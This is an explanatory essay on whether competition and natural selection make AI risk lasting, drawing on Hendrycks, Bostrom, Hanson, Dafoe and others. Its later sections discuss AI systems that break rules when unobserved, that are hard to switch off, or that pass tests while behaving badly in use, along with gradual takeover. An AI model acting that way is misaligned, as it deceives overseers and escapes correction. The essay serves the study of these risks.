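# Competition and natural selection as a lasting source of AI risk

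## Two pictures of when AI is dangerous

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do with their minds, such as writing, planning and scientific research. AI safety is the field that studies how these machines could cause harm and how people might prevent it. Part of the field studies the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or leaves people with no further say over their own future. Researchers who take that possibility seriously disagree about how likely it is and, less openly, about how long the danger would last.

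Some people who worry about AI expect a single dangerous period. At some point companies or states build AI that is more capable than people, and for a few years it is unclear whether anyone can control the new systems, or can keep terrorists and would-be dictators from using them. If humanity gets through those years, it is safe, or at least much safer than before. Others think the danger comes from competition. Firms, states and perhaps AI systems that hold back for humanity's sake lose ground to those that do not, and this continues for as long as they compete, however well the first powerful systems turn out.

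In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a single dangerous period that humanity passes through. It begins with the arrival of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, which Amodei thought might be only one or two years away. Amodei calls this a "rite of passage" and imagines the same story on thousands of planets, where a species survives industrialization and nuclear weapons, then meets "the hardest and final challenge" when it learns to build machines that think. A species that gets through reaches a far better world. In this account, competition is a reason nobody can take the passage slowly. If one company declines to build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. Amodei hopes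 that people can use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent later problems, but grants that this is not guaranteed.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi points out that writers on the future tend to contrast a future humanity chooses with extinction or an AI takeover. Humanity could also avoid extinction and still not choose its future, because competition between actors determines how the world develops. Assadi's definition of this possibility excludes near-term extinction, even when rivalry is partly to blame, as in a nuclear war. It covers only the uncontrolled competition that continues if humanity survives.

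Both pictures could be true. The arrival of powerful AI might bring some years of exceptional danger, and competition might pose a smaller danger in every century after that. People disagree about how safe the survivors of those first years would be.

### Where the idea of a lasting danger comes from

The idea that machines might displace people through something like evolution is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, proposed that humans were creating their own successors, since machines were improving far faster than any animal or plant and people were becoming more subservient to them every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that competition among future minds could remove everything people value without any sudden disaster. Dan Hendrycks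 (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied this reasoning to AI systems and concluded that the most influential ones are likely to be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that economies, cultures and states could stop serving people once they no longer depend on human work, without any AI plotting to seize power.

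Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to maintain and reproduce them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled this conjecture mathematically and found that dependence on humans can favour helpful behaviour, but only under conditions that may no longer hold as AI becomes more autonomous.

### The basic terms

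An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper on the value of preventing such events, opens with a comparison by Derek Parfit. A war that kills 99% of people is an immense tragedy, but the survivors may rebuild over the following centuries, whereas a war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe. Some events that kill nobody also qualify. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) includes futures in which humanity gets locked into a failed world with no way back. A worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would be one example. Much of the writing on competition concerns this kind of permanent loss, in which humanity survives.

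The hazard rate is the chance of existential catastrophe in a given period, provided none has happened before. Ord's best guess is about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and about 1 in 6 for the twenty-first, though he warns that such numbers cannot be precise. If the hazard rate stays at *r* per century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Humanity's chance of lasting ten more centuries is therefore roughly 16 percent at a rate of 1 in 6, and 99 percent at 1 in 1,000. But even at 1 in 1,000, the chance of survival drops to one half after about 700 centuries, which is short compared with the billion years or so that Ord expects the Earth to remain habitable. Ord therefore sets the goal of "existential security", a state in which risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this requires the yearly risk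 either to keep falling or to be extremely small.

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the near future. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that on many planets a species discovers science, soon builds devices it could destroy itself with, and then either limits their use or perishes. Ord dates the start of humanity's time of perils to the first atomic bomb. Thorstad uses an example to show why the length of this period matters. A person who faces a one-in-five chance of death on each day of a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, has a 64 percent chance of surviving and good reason to concentrate on those two days. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die, whatever precautions they took.

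Ord expects the time of perils to end within a few centuries, because humanity cannot survive for long at the present level of risk and must either reduce it or destroy itself. This follows from the arithmetic, but it gives no reason to think that the risk will come down. Ord's hope that it will rests on humanity's capacity to become wiser and take control of its fate. Thorstad is doubtful, because if new technology makes the present dangerous, later and more powerful technology might make the future more dangerous still. The picture of AI's arrival as a single dangerous passage is a shorter version of the time of perils, with years in place of centuries and one technology in place of several. It has the same weakness, since surviving the arrival of AI would not by itself end the danger.

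Alignment is the degree to which a system does what humans want. If a shop sets a program to raise sales and it does so by misleading customers, the program is poorly aligned with what the customers want and probably with what the shopkeeper intended. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to social systems. In their sense, a fishing industry is poorly aligned if every boat owner wants the fish to last but the boats together empty the sea, even though there may be nothing wrong with any single boat. This wider use matters here because an economy could drift away from what humans want even if every AI system in it faithfully obeyed its owner.

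A multipolar world contains several powerful actors, none of which can set rules for the rest. For example, no nuclear-armed state can forbid the others to build a new weapon or train a new AI system. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the opposite case, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic that could stop any country from training a forbidden AI system would be a singleton. So would a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom's examples of singletons can all solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better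 off if all held back but each actor does better by pressing on.

If the danger from AI is a single passage, the hazard rate climbs steeply around the arrival of powerful AI and then falls close to zero, whereas if the danger is lasting, the rate stays up for as long as the world remains multipolar and its competition uncontrolled. Even a rate of 1 percent per century would leave humanity only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred centuries. A slow loss of human influence is harder to describe with a hazard rate than a war is, because it has no date, but one can still ask how likely the loss is to become irreversible in a given century. Both pictures allow that AI might end the time of perils by placing civilization under a single authority able to manage its risks, a suggestion of Bostrom's that Thorstad mentions and sets aside. The passage would then make humanity safer because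 it ended the competition, although a bad authority could itself be a catastrophe.

### Competition, selection and races

Arguments about AI often conflate competition, selection and races. Actors compete when they want something that not all of them can have. Selection occurs when variants that spread or survive better become a larger share of a population. In a race, each actor hurries because the others do. The three often occur together, and each can make the others worse, but each can also occur without the others.

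Suppose a hundred firms sell contracts drafted by an AI system, and each employs a lawyer to read every draft before it goes to the client. The firms compete because there are too few clients to go round. If clients refuse to buy a contract that no lawyer has read, the firms may compete for decades without any of them dropping the reviewer, and without one kind of firm crowding out another. Competition in this market protects human oversight, because a firm that dropped its reviewer would lose business.

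In another version of the case, the clients no longer care, and ninety of the firms keep their reviewer out of habit while ten do without. All the firms start at the same size. New clients are so plentiful that no firm has to take business from another, and the ninety are content to stay the same size. The ten have lower costs and use the savings to grow by 10 percent a year. After twenty-four years they sell more contracts than the ninety combined, so most contracts no longer get human review. This happened although no firm lost a client to a rival, no manager changed their mind, and nobody hurried. Selection caused the change, and a survey of the managers' intentions would not have revealed it.

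A race is different because firms drop their reviewers in response to what they expect of each other. Suppose two firms are preparing to launch the same new service, and both would like to spend a year on careful review first. Each expects the other to skip the review and believes that whoever launches first will win the market, so both skip it. The reviewer disappears at the planning stage, without either firm having grown, shrunk or closed. A race can even occur without a shared prize. Firms in separate countries, with no clients in common, might rush to dismiss their reviewers because each has heard that everyone else is doing so.

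Actual cases tend to be mixtures. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI. This is competition, and it is also selection if the firms that fall behind shrink or close. Hendrycks describes a more gradual route within a competitive economy, in which overseers check the AI's work carefully at first, then let the checks lapse for the sake of efficiency after months or years without a correction. Bostrom observes that powers which foresee being outcompeted may give up ideals that put them at a disadvantage before any rival has overtaken them, so a change that might have taken many generations of selection happens almost at once.

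These differences affect which remedies would work. If two firms hurry only because each fears the other, a verifiable promise by both to delay may be enough to stop them. Such a promise would not help with the ten firms that grew without hurrying. To keep the reviewer there, somebody would have to change what is profitable, perhaps by taxing unread contracts or making firms liable for the mistakes in them. Competition itself may need no remedy. Assadi notes that people can set it up on purpose, as when businesses compete for customers or politicians for votes, and that a future with a lot of competition could still be one that humanity had chosen. The worrying kind arises from uncoordinated actions that serve no common purpose.

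How much weight the picture of a lasting danger deserves depends on why the danger would last and what could end the competition. One reason to doubt that it would last is that by the time the first powerful systems had proved safe, people would have years of experience with them, and well-behaved AI could help guard against AI that behaves badly. Those who expect the danger to persist reply that one developer's safe system offers little protection if a rival's less scrupulous system spreads faster. Lo and Zhao add that alignment established through control may erode once the control ends. Assadi names three things that could end the competition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or technology that makes defence so much easier than attack that each community can ignore what its rivals do. Without one of these, Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could choose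 its future.

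## Futures that competition produces and nobody chooses

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Suppose the actors who were dominant before the competition began could have decided the course of the world together. The future was evolutionary if the actual world ends up significantly different from the one they would have chosen, and stays different.

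The definition leaves out compromises. Suppose three powers want different things from the settlement of space and agree to split it in a way none of them would have picked alone. All three may be disappointed, but Assadi treats any outcome as chosen if the dominant actors might have accepted it in bargaining. The definition also leaves out competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election, because whoever set it up can change the rules if they dislike the results.

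An evolutionary future need not be bad. If the kings and bishops of medieval Europe could have voted on the modern world, they would probably have rejected it, and many people today are glad that those kings and bishops had no vote. A future is evolutionary because of how it comes about, so anyone who claims that it would be worse than a chosen one needs a further argument.

### The spread of farming

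Assadi's main historical example is the replacement of foraging by farming. Farming produces more food from the same area of land, so farming societies grew larger than foraging bands and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers, and the writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it and Stone Age people had no way to make such a choice for the whole species.

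This account makes two claims that archaeologists and geneticists can test: that farmers displaced foragers, and that farming left people worse off.

Ancient DNA supports the claim about displacement in Europe. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) combined simulations of farmers and foragers with genetic data from 618 Europeans of the period. Farming advanced across the continent at about one kilometre a year. Realistic rates of learning and intermarriage barely changed that speed in the simulations, so it is weak evidence of how farming spread, and ancestry is better evidence. If foragers had mostly learned farming from their neighbours, their genes would have survived in the farming population, yet the incoming farmers supplied more than 75 percent of the ancestry across Neolithic Europe. The simulations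 matched this only when fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year and the two groups very rarely had children together. Farming reached Denmark more than a thousand years later than central Europe, and *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* describes an abrupt change there too, with little genetic contribution from local foragers. About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced those farmers.

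The genetic evidence does not show that farmers won by fighting. In the simplest model LaPolice and colleagues used, foragers begin at a twentieth of the farmers' population density, and farming spreads through migration, population growth and some learning, without battles. Assadi's argument assumes only that a way of life spread because it supported more people, whatever anyone thought of it.

The beginnings of farming fit less neatly, because people did choose part of what happened. Farming reached Europe from Anatolia, where local foragers had taken it up themselves. Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, proposes that greater differences between seasons led foragers to settle down and store food for the lean months, and that settled life then made farming easier to invent. At least seven unconnected populations invented it, and climate data suggest that neighbours also adopted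 it faster where the seasons differed more. These people were choosing a way to get through the winter. Their sensible local decisions added up to the disappearance of foraging from most of the world, which none of them had decided on.

The claim that farming left people worse off is less well supported. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, note that researchers often find stunted growth and small adult bodies among the earliest farmers, though the pattern varies by region. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* cites a growing body of research finding that foragers and farmers in many regions differed less in body size, diet and infectious disease than the classic studies suggested. Even where farmers were clearly less healthy, it is hard to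 know what foragers would have chosen had they known everything that would follow, including cities and modern medicine. Farming is therefore good evidence that competition can transform the world without anyone deciding that it should, but much weaker evidence that the result is worse than what people would have chosen.

### Two ways for competition to have the last word

The industrial revolution changed what was advantageous, so farming societies did not stay as they were. For an evolutionary future to last, something must prevent another change of this kind, and Assadi describes two mechanisms that could do so.

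One future that competition could produce is a stable equilibrium. If technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that are most competitive at that point will remain so. Any community that departs from them will lose ground, even tens of thousands of years later.

The other mechanism is that competition changes what the actors want, which can shape the future even after the competition ends. Suppose firms employ digital workers and keep copying whichever ones work hardest. After a thousand rounds of copying, everyone agrees to stop competing and decide together what the future should be like. By then, most of the voters are workers who were copied because they were devoted to their jobs, and they vote for a world full of work.

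The economist Robin Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* that descendants who have gone through enough selection, biological or artificial, will simply and abstractly value having more descendants. He partly retreats from this in *More On Evolved Values*, where he argues that the conscious mind is something like a press secretary for the rest of the mind, and that the values it professes serve mainly to make a good impression. An evolved agent might therefore act so as to multiply while sincerely professing more attractive values.

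### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's paper of 2004 contains two scenarios in which intelligence and complexity keep growing while the things people value in minds disappear.

The "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario begins with uploading, a hypothetical technology for scanning a brain and running it as a computer program. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can rent an arithmetic module when it does its accounts. Later it can rent modules to put its thoughts into words and to run its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The remaining economy could be richer and cleverer than any before it and still contain nobody who experiences anything.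 Bostrom considers this a disaster because the machines would not be conscious, not because they would have replaced biological humans. In his view, a conscious mind on a silicon chip would matter as much as one in a brain.

This outcome depends on separate modules being more efficient than human-like minds. But modules might need so much tailoring to one another that a bundle of roughly human size and shape works best. Bostrom accepts that possibility but sees no compelling reason to count on it, since human minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurons. The outcome also depends on useful abilities being possible without consciousness. If anything that plans and speaks as well as a person must also have experiences, outsourcing cannot produce an economy without conscious beings.

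In the scenario called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy humour, love, games, music and friendship for their own sake, and the dispositions behind these pleasures helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, though, the fittest worker might be one who does only drab, repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

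Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as forms of display. A peacock's tail is useless except as proof that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and human wit or generosity may work in a similar way. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce by copying. An auditor who inspects a mind directly could also certify its qualities more efficiently than any performance could. And some displays, such as macho posturing that leads to gang violence, are not worth preserving.

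The workers in such a world would not necessarily be unhappy. In a passage of *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) warns against imagining how we would feel in their place. A mind built for constant work might enjoy it. The complaint in the 2004 paper is that a world of nothing but such work would be badly impoverished even if the workers were conscious.

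### Hanson's colonists

The competitors in Hanson (1998), *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, are settlers spreading between the stars. The paper makes few assumptions about them. They differ in what they value, and distant colonies can act on their own preferences. Nobody can enforce a property claim on an unsettled star, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Each colony grows at its star for a time, then launches "seeds" towards others. If a colony waits *s* years before launching, and its seeds fly a distance *x* at speed *v*, one generation takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years, ignoring the time needed to stop. The frontier advances at *x*/*T*.

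Suppose stars are 10 light-years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. One group of settlers stays 80 years at each star. Another stays 180 years because it likes to build cities and enjoy them. The fast group advances 10 light-years per century and the slow group half that. After 100,000 years, the fast group's frontier is 10,000 light-years out. The slow group's frontier would be at 5,000 light-years, but the slow group now finds nearly every star already occupied.

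Selection at the frontier also eliminates any surplus a colony might have had. Many seeds fail on the way, for instance by hitting dust. Hanson writes *G* for the number of seeds a colony launches divided by the number it must launch for one to survive. If *G* is above 1, the colony could have launched sooner or aimed further and still replaced itself, and settlers who do so will pull ahead of those who don't. The settlers at the frontier will therefore be those who achieve the highest *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more. In the usual case *G* is exactly 1, so although a colony may turn a star's resources into an enormous number of seeds, on average only one founds another colony.

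One of Hanson's aims was to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. In the model, few colonists remain far behind the frontier, and those who do are hurrying to catch up, so a region the wave has passed through may look almost dead and still hold vast resources. These unused resources make up much of the waste.

How far the model applies depends on how settlers travel. *Space races*, a later study of rapid settlement, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Settlers who launched long-range probes from a few places would pass through few generations, and competition among them might produce different strategies. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

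In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a version of the race in which coordination could help from one in which it could fail. If all the settlers would rather go slowly and build something, they all lose by racing and all have a reason to agree on a limit. Carlsmith puts the burning of the cosmic commons in this group. But some settlers might be like locusts, wanting only to grow and consume as fast as possible, and they would have no reason to accept a limit. Hanson's assumptions suggest that the first case could turn into the second. Settlers who regret the race may start it, but after enough generations the frontier will belong to those who do not mind it, so an agreement would have to come early.

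### Value erosion

Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the loss that such processes could bring "value erosion". A familiar worry is that a race pushes developers to give up caution. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, extends this worry to anything people value that reduces competitive performance. Possible examples from today's global economy are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. A chapter by Dafoe (2022) adds that Mark Zuckerberg had prepared to tell Congress, if anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explains that when a practice gives one group an advantage, its rivals must eventually adopt the practice or lose their resources to that group.

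Value erosion is the drastic loss of what matters through competitive pressure, without any sudden disaster. It differs from extinction because civilization continues, and may even be huge and wealthy. It also differs from an AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems seize power from people. Dafoe's example is Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which evolved machine minds displace biological humans from the economy without a single event in which a superintelligence takes over. Dafoe compares this kind of harm to the urban sprawl and climate change that followed the combustion engine, which are hard to blame on any one person or group.

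These outcomes can still overlap. Competing firms might release the system that seizes power, and people might slowly die out once they were no longer useful. The outcomes are worth separating because they call for different remedies. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants will not seize power for itself, but it may help the owner compete and so speed up the erosion. Carlsmith adds that good values can be a handicap. Someone who refuses to lie, or who has frail human bodies to protect, competes against others without these burdens, and better control of AI does not change that.

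### Would it be a catastrophe?

Value erosion is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is both drastic and permanent. Assadi points out that a future could qualify and still have positive value, if it fell dramatically short of what was possible. Competition has produced many good things, but fitness and goodness are different properties, and nobody has shown that they are perfectly correlated. If the best possible future is many times better than a good one, a loose correlation between fitness and goodness could mean losing most of the possible value.

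This argument is too broad, because a future that humanity deliberately chose might also fall far short of the best possible one if people chose badly or settled for a mediocre compromise. Competition is to blame only for the difference between what it produces and what people would have achieved without it. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

Conscious beings who enjoy things for their own sake could survive without declining in number while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking, because others multiply faster. Bostrom calls this a disaster even though nobody loses anything they already have, since matter and energy that could have supported good lives go to agents that do nothing worthwhile with them. A shrinking share isn't always a loss, though. If robots with no feelings produced enough new wealth, conscious beings could own a smaller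 part of the total and still have more than before.

Hanson is far less worried. *Earth: A Status Report* is a reply to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander fears that competition will eventually force our descendants to give up everything they value. Hanson answers that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, including at least half a billion years of creatures with brains, and that those creatures' lives have on average been worth living. Values will keep changing, as they always have. If our descendants came to communicate by text and mostly lost interest in music, Hanson would not think this terrible, let alone terrible enough to justify putting a single AI in charge of everything. Hanson fears that a single global system might decay, destroy itself or stop civilization from expanding.

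Bostrom replies to arguments of this kind in his paper. Whatever the odds were, only creatures on a planet where evolution went well could look back on its record, so the record is weak evidence that evolution tends to go well. And even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, the trend might not continue under new conditions. Dafoe gives a reason to expect new conditions. Human welfare and liberty grew after the industrial revolution perhaps because machines made human labour more productive, so national power came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces that labour, and governments need less support from their citizens, competition may stop favouring welfare and liberty.

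Beren Millidge partly agrees with Hanson in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values?* (2026), a talk given in December 2025. Millidge argues that kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats came out of harsh competition, because groups that cooperate are stronger than loners and need ways to punish defectors. Competition also does not always produce uniformity. Plankton compete fiercely in much the same water and remain highly diverse, partly because when one species becomes very common, others come under pressure to evolve ways of countering it. But Millidge also lists conditions for cooperative values to evolve, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings with others who remember, and limited ability to calculate. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. AI systems that could work this out might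 still cooperate, but they would not need anything we would call a value.

Hanson's evidence is strong against the claim that competition always destroys what is good, which is hard to reconcile with the existence of music or friendship. It is much less informative about competitors who can copy themselves in seconds or inspect one another's thoughts, since no creature has lived that way. Bostrom describes such competitors, but only as possibilities, to show that confidence in a good outcome is unjustified.

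### Why uncompetitive practices survive today

Anyone who fears an evolutionary future has to explain why so many current practices seem to hold their followers back. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and, Assadi suggests, relaxing the rules would help their economies. Some political constitutions and many features of world religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. If competition were as powerful as people with this fear suppose, one might expect it to have eliminated such practices.

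Assadi's first reply is that people can afford these practices because they live far above subsistence, and that this may be temporary. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back down. The economist Thomas Malthus similarly argued that extra income makes the population grow until living standards fall again. Bostrom explains why the past two centuries seem to refute this by noting that human desires lag behind human circumstances. People want sex and children, but few want as many descendants as possible; otherwise, many more men would try to donate to sperm banks. Human reproduction is also slow. Neither limit need apply to uploads or AI systems, whose numbers could double within days. Even settlers moving outwards at the speed of light could not add resources fast enough to keep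 up with steady doubling, so promising every copy a minimum income would soon bankrupt whoever made the promise.

The second reply is that technology now changes too fast for selection to run to completion. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a fair criticism only if the next war will be different. An institution that suits one level of technology may not have time to displace its rivals before the technology changes and favors a different institution. If technological change slows or stops, the institutions best suited to it will have time to displace the others.

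Both replies are plausible, but on their own they place the danger in a distant age when growth has ended and invention has slowed. Bostrom's point about copying could bring it much nearer. Selection takes a certain number of generations to work, and a digital mind might produce a new generation in an afternoon, compared with 25 years for a human family. But AI could also speed up invention, which would keep changing what is advantageous and protect uncompetitive practices for longer. How soon competition starts eliminating those practices again therefore depends on whether AI systems multiply and change faster than the conditions they compete under.

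## The argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish

Selection among AI systems could work far faster than it did among farmers and foragers, and Hendrycks argues that the systems it favours will mostly be bad for people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems differ from one another, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others.
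2. Competition among companies and among militaries makes selection strong enough to outweigh much of what developers do for safety.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The most successful AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, and they will gain influence at human expense.

Hendrycks presents the conclusion as likely, and allows that unprecedented worldwide coordination could block it by ending the competition.

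### When natural selection applies

The first premise restates three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: variation, retention of traits, and differences in fitness. None of them requires DNA. AI systems vary because different organizations, such as banks and armies, want different things from them. They retain traits because developers build new systems from old ones. Sometimes a developer copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, and adjusts them for a new task. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch usually reuses designs and data that worked before. The systems differ in fitness because customers buy some more than others, and rivals imitate the ones that sell.

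Hendrycks points out that web browsers evolved in this way. Microsoft protected Internet Explorer by making it hard to remove and necessary for some websites, but it became slow and insecure, and people stopped using it. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and moved to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design had spread to a rival's product.

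Few people in this debate dispute the first premise, but it proves little by itself, because racehorses and bread recipes also meet Lewontin's conditions and don't threaten humanity.

### How fast a trait can spread

Suppose 1 percent of a population of AI agents have a trait that makes them multiply 10 percent faster per generation than the rest, where a generation is one round of copying. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The trait reaches half the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which takes about 48 generations. An observer might not notice much for the first half of that time, since the share after 24 generations is still only 9 percent.

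With human generations of 25 years, this would take 1,200 years. With a new generation of agents every six months, it would take 24 years, and with one every day, about seven weeks.

Biologists state the general rule as the Price equation, w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz), where *z* measures a trait, *w* is the number of copies a system leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term on the right is the effect of selection, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes between a system and its copies, such as when developers retrain the copies to be more honest. In the example, the first term equals 0.1 × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of agents with the trait, so the trait spreads slowly while it is rare and fastest when about half the agents have it.

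The same arithmetic applies to any trait, including honesty. Developers could cancel an unwanted trait's 10 percent advantage by deleting one in eleven of the agents with that trait in every generation, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. But they would have to recognise which agents had the trait.

### What makes a system selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it helps an organism or system to spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The behaviour need not be intentional. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, gets into its host by infecting an ant and making it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, this causes a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made male lions kind to all cubs would soon die out. Cuckoos leave their eggs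 for other birds to raise, which gives them time to find more food and lay more eggs.

An AI system could be selfish in the same sense. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus illegal ones, so it will do better whenever a crime is profitable and goes unnoticed, even if that is rare. Some traits could help a system spread regardless of who owned it. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An agent built into a company's daily operations is more likely to be running in ten years than one that is easy to switch off.

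This definition is very broad. Hendrycks says an AI is often behaving selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves a person without a job, although the software may only be doing what its buyer asked. So even if selection favours selfishness in this sense, it might not favour systems that lie, seize resources or resist control, and the conclusion depends on at least some of those behaviours.

Evolution has also produced a good deal of kindness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group who have failed to feed, and people in every society help strangers. Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms known to produce such behaviour would protect humans from AI. Animals return favours only to partners with something to offer, and humans might have as little to offer AI systems as ravens have to offer us. Selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by how closely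 the two are related, exceeds the cost, but AI systems would be far more closely related to one another than to us. Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't, but chimpanzees that are generous within their own troop are vicious towards outsiders, and AI systems might form groups without us.

Another objection is that a very intelligent AI might reason its way to morality. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if moral truths exist, if acting on them is good for humans, and if the AI chooses to act on them. For example, an AI convinced that it should maximise pleasure might replace humans with AI systems that use less space and energy.

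The argument about favours is weaker at present, because humans still have a lot to offer AI systems. People own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which systems to copy. While that remains true, a system that serves people well has an advantage, and selection might make AI systems tame, as it did with dogs.

### Domesticated and feral evolution

*The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Boudry and Friederich, bases its reply to Hendrycks on this comparison. A breeder who lets only the calmest dogs have puppies satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions. The dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and calm dogs leave more descendants. People have often killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Hendrycks's first premise is true of this kind of selection, but the evidence for his third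 premise comes from animals that nobody bred. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it determines whether the resulting creatures are selfish.

Boudry and Friederich take a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents, variation comes in small undirected steps, and nobody guides the selection. AI development is far from this. Developers borrow from rivals as well as from their own earlier systems, make large deliberate changes, and choose what to release. Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important.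 That seems right, because borrowing between companies doesn't always weaken selection. A design that sells may spread faster if rivals can copy it, as Chrome's did.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. AI evolution is domesticated as long as humans decide which systems to copy, and it becomes feral when they no longer do. So far it has been domesticated. OpenAI developed GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. But a domesticated system can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI to kill. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so nobody can predict selfishness from selection alone.

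If they are right, Hendrycks's argument rests mainly on the second premise. Even breeders who control all the copying may be unable to choose freely if choosing safe systems puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Some critics expected competition to erode the safety of nuclear power, which is now one of the safest sources of energy.

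Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor and that its developers understand it less well than engineers understand reactors. But plant breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. They sometimes produced a poisonous potato by accident, but such accidents did not make their selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

One objection is that an AI that understood its developers' criteria could hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that this seems to presuppose a selfish AI, so it cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But selection can favour passing a test even if no human or machine plans to cheat. Cuckoo eggs came to resemble the host's eggs because hosts threw out the ones that didn't. Similarly, if some AI systems happen to behave well in tests but badly in use, testing will leave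 them in place and remove the systems that also behave badly in tests. Boudry and Friederich also say that designers would have to miss the growing selfishness over many generations, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. It is fair to ask for such a reason, and experiments can help to show how easily designers miss these traits.

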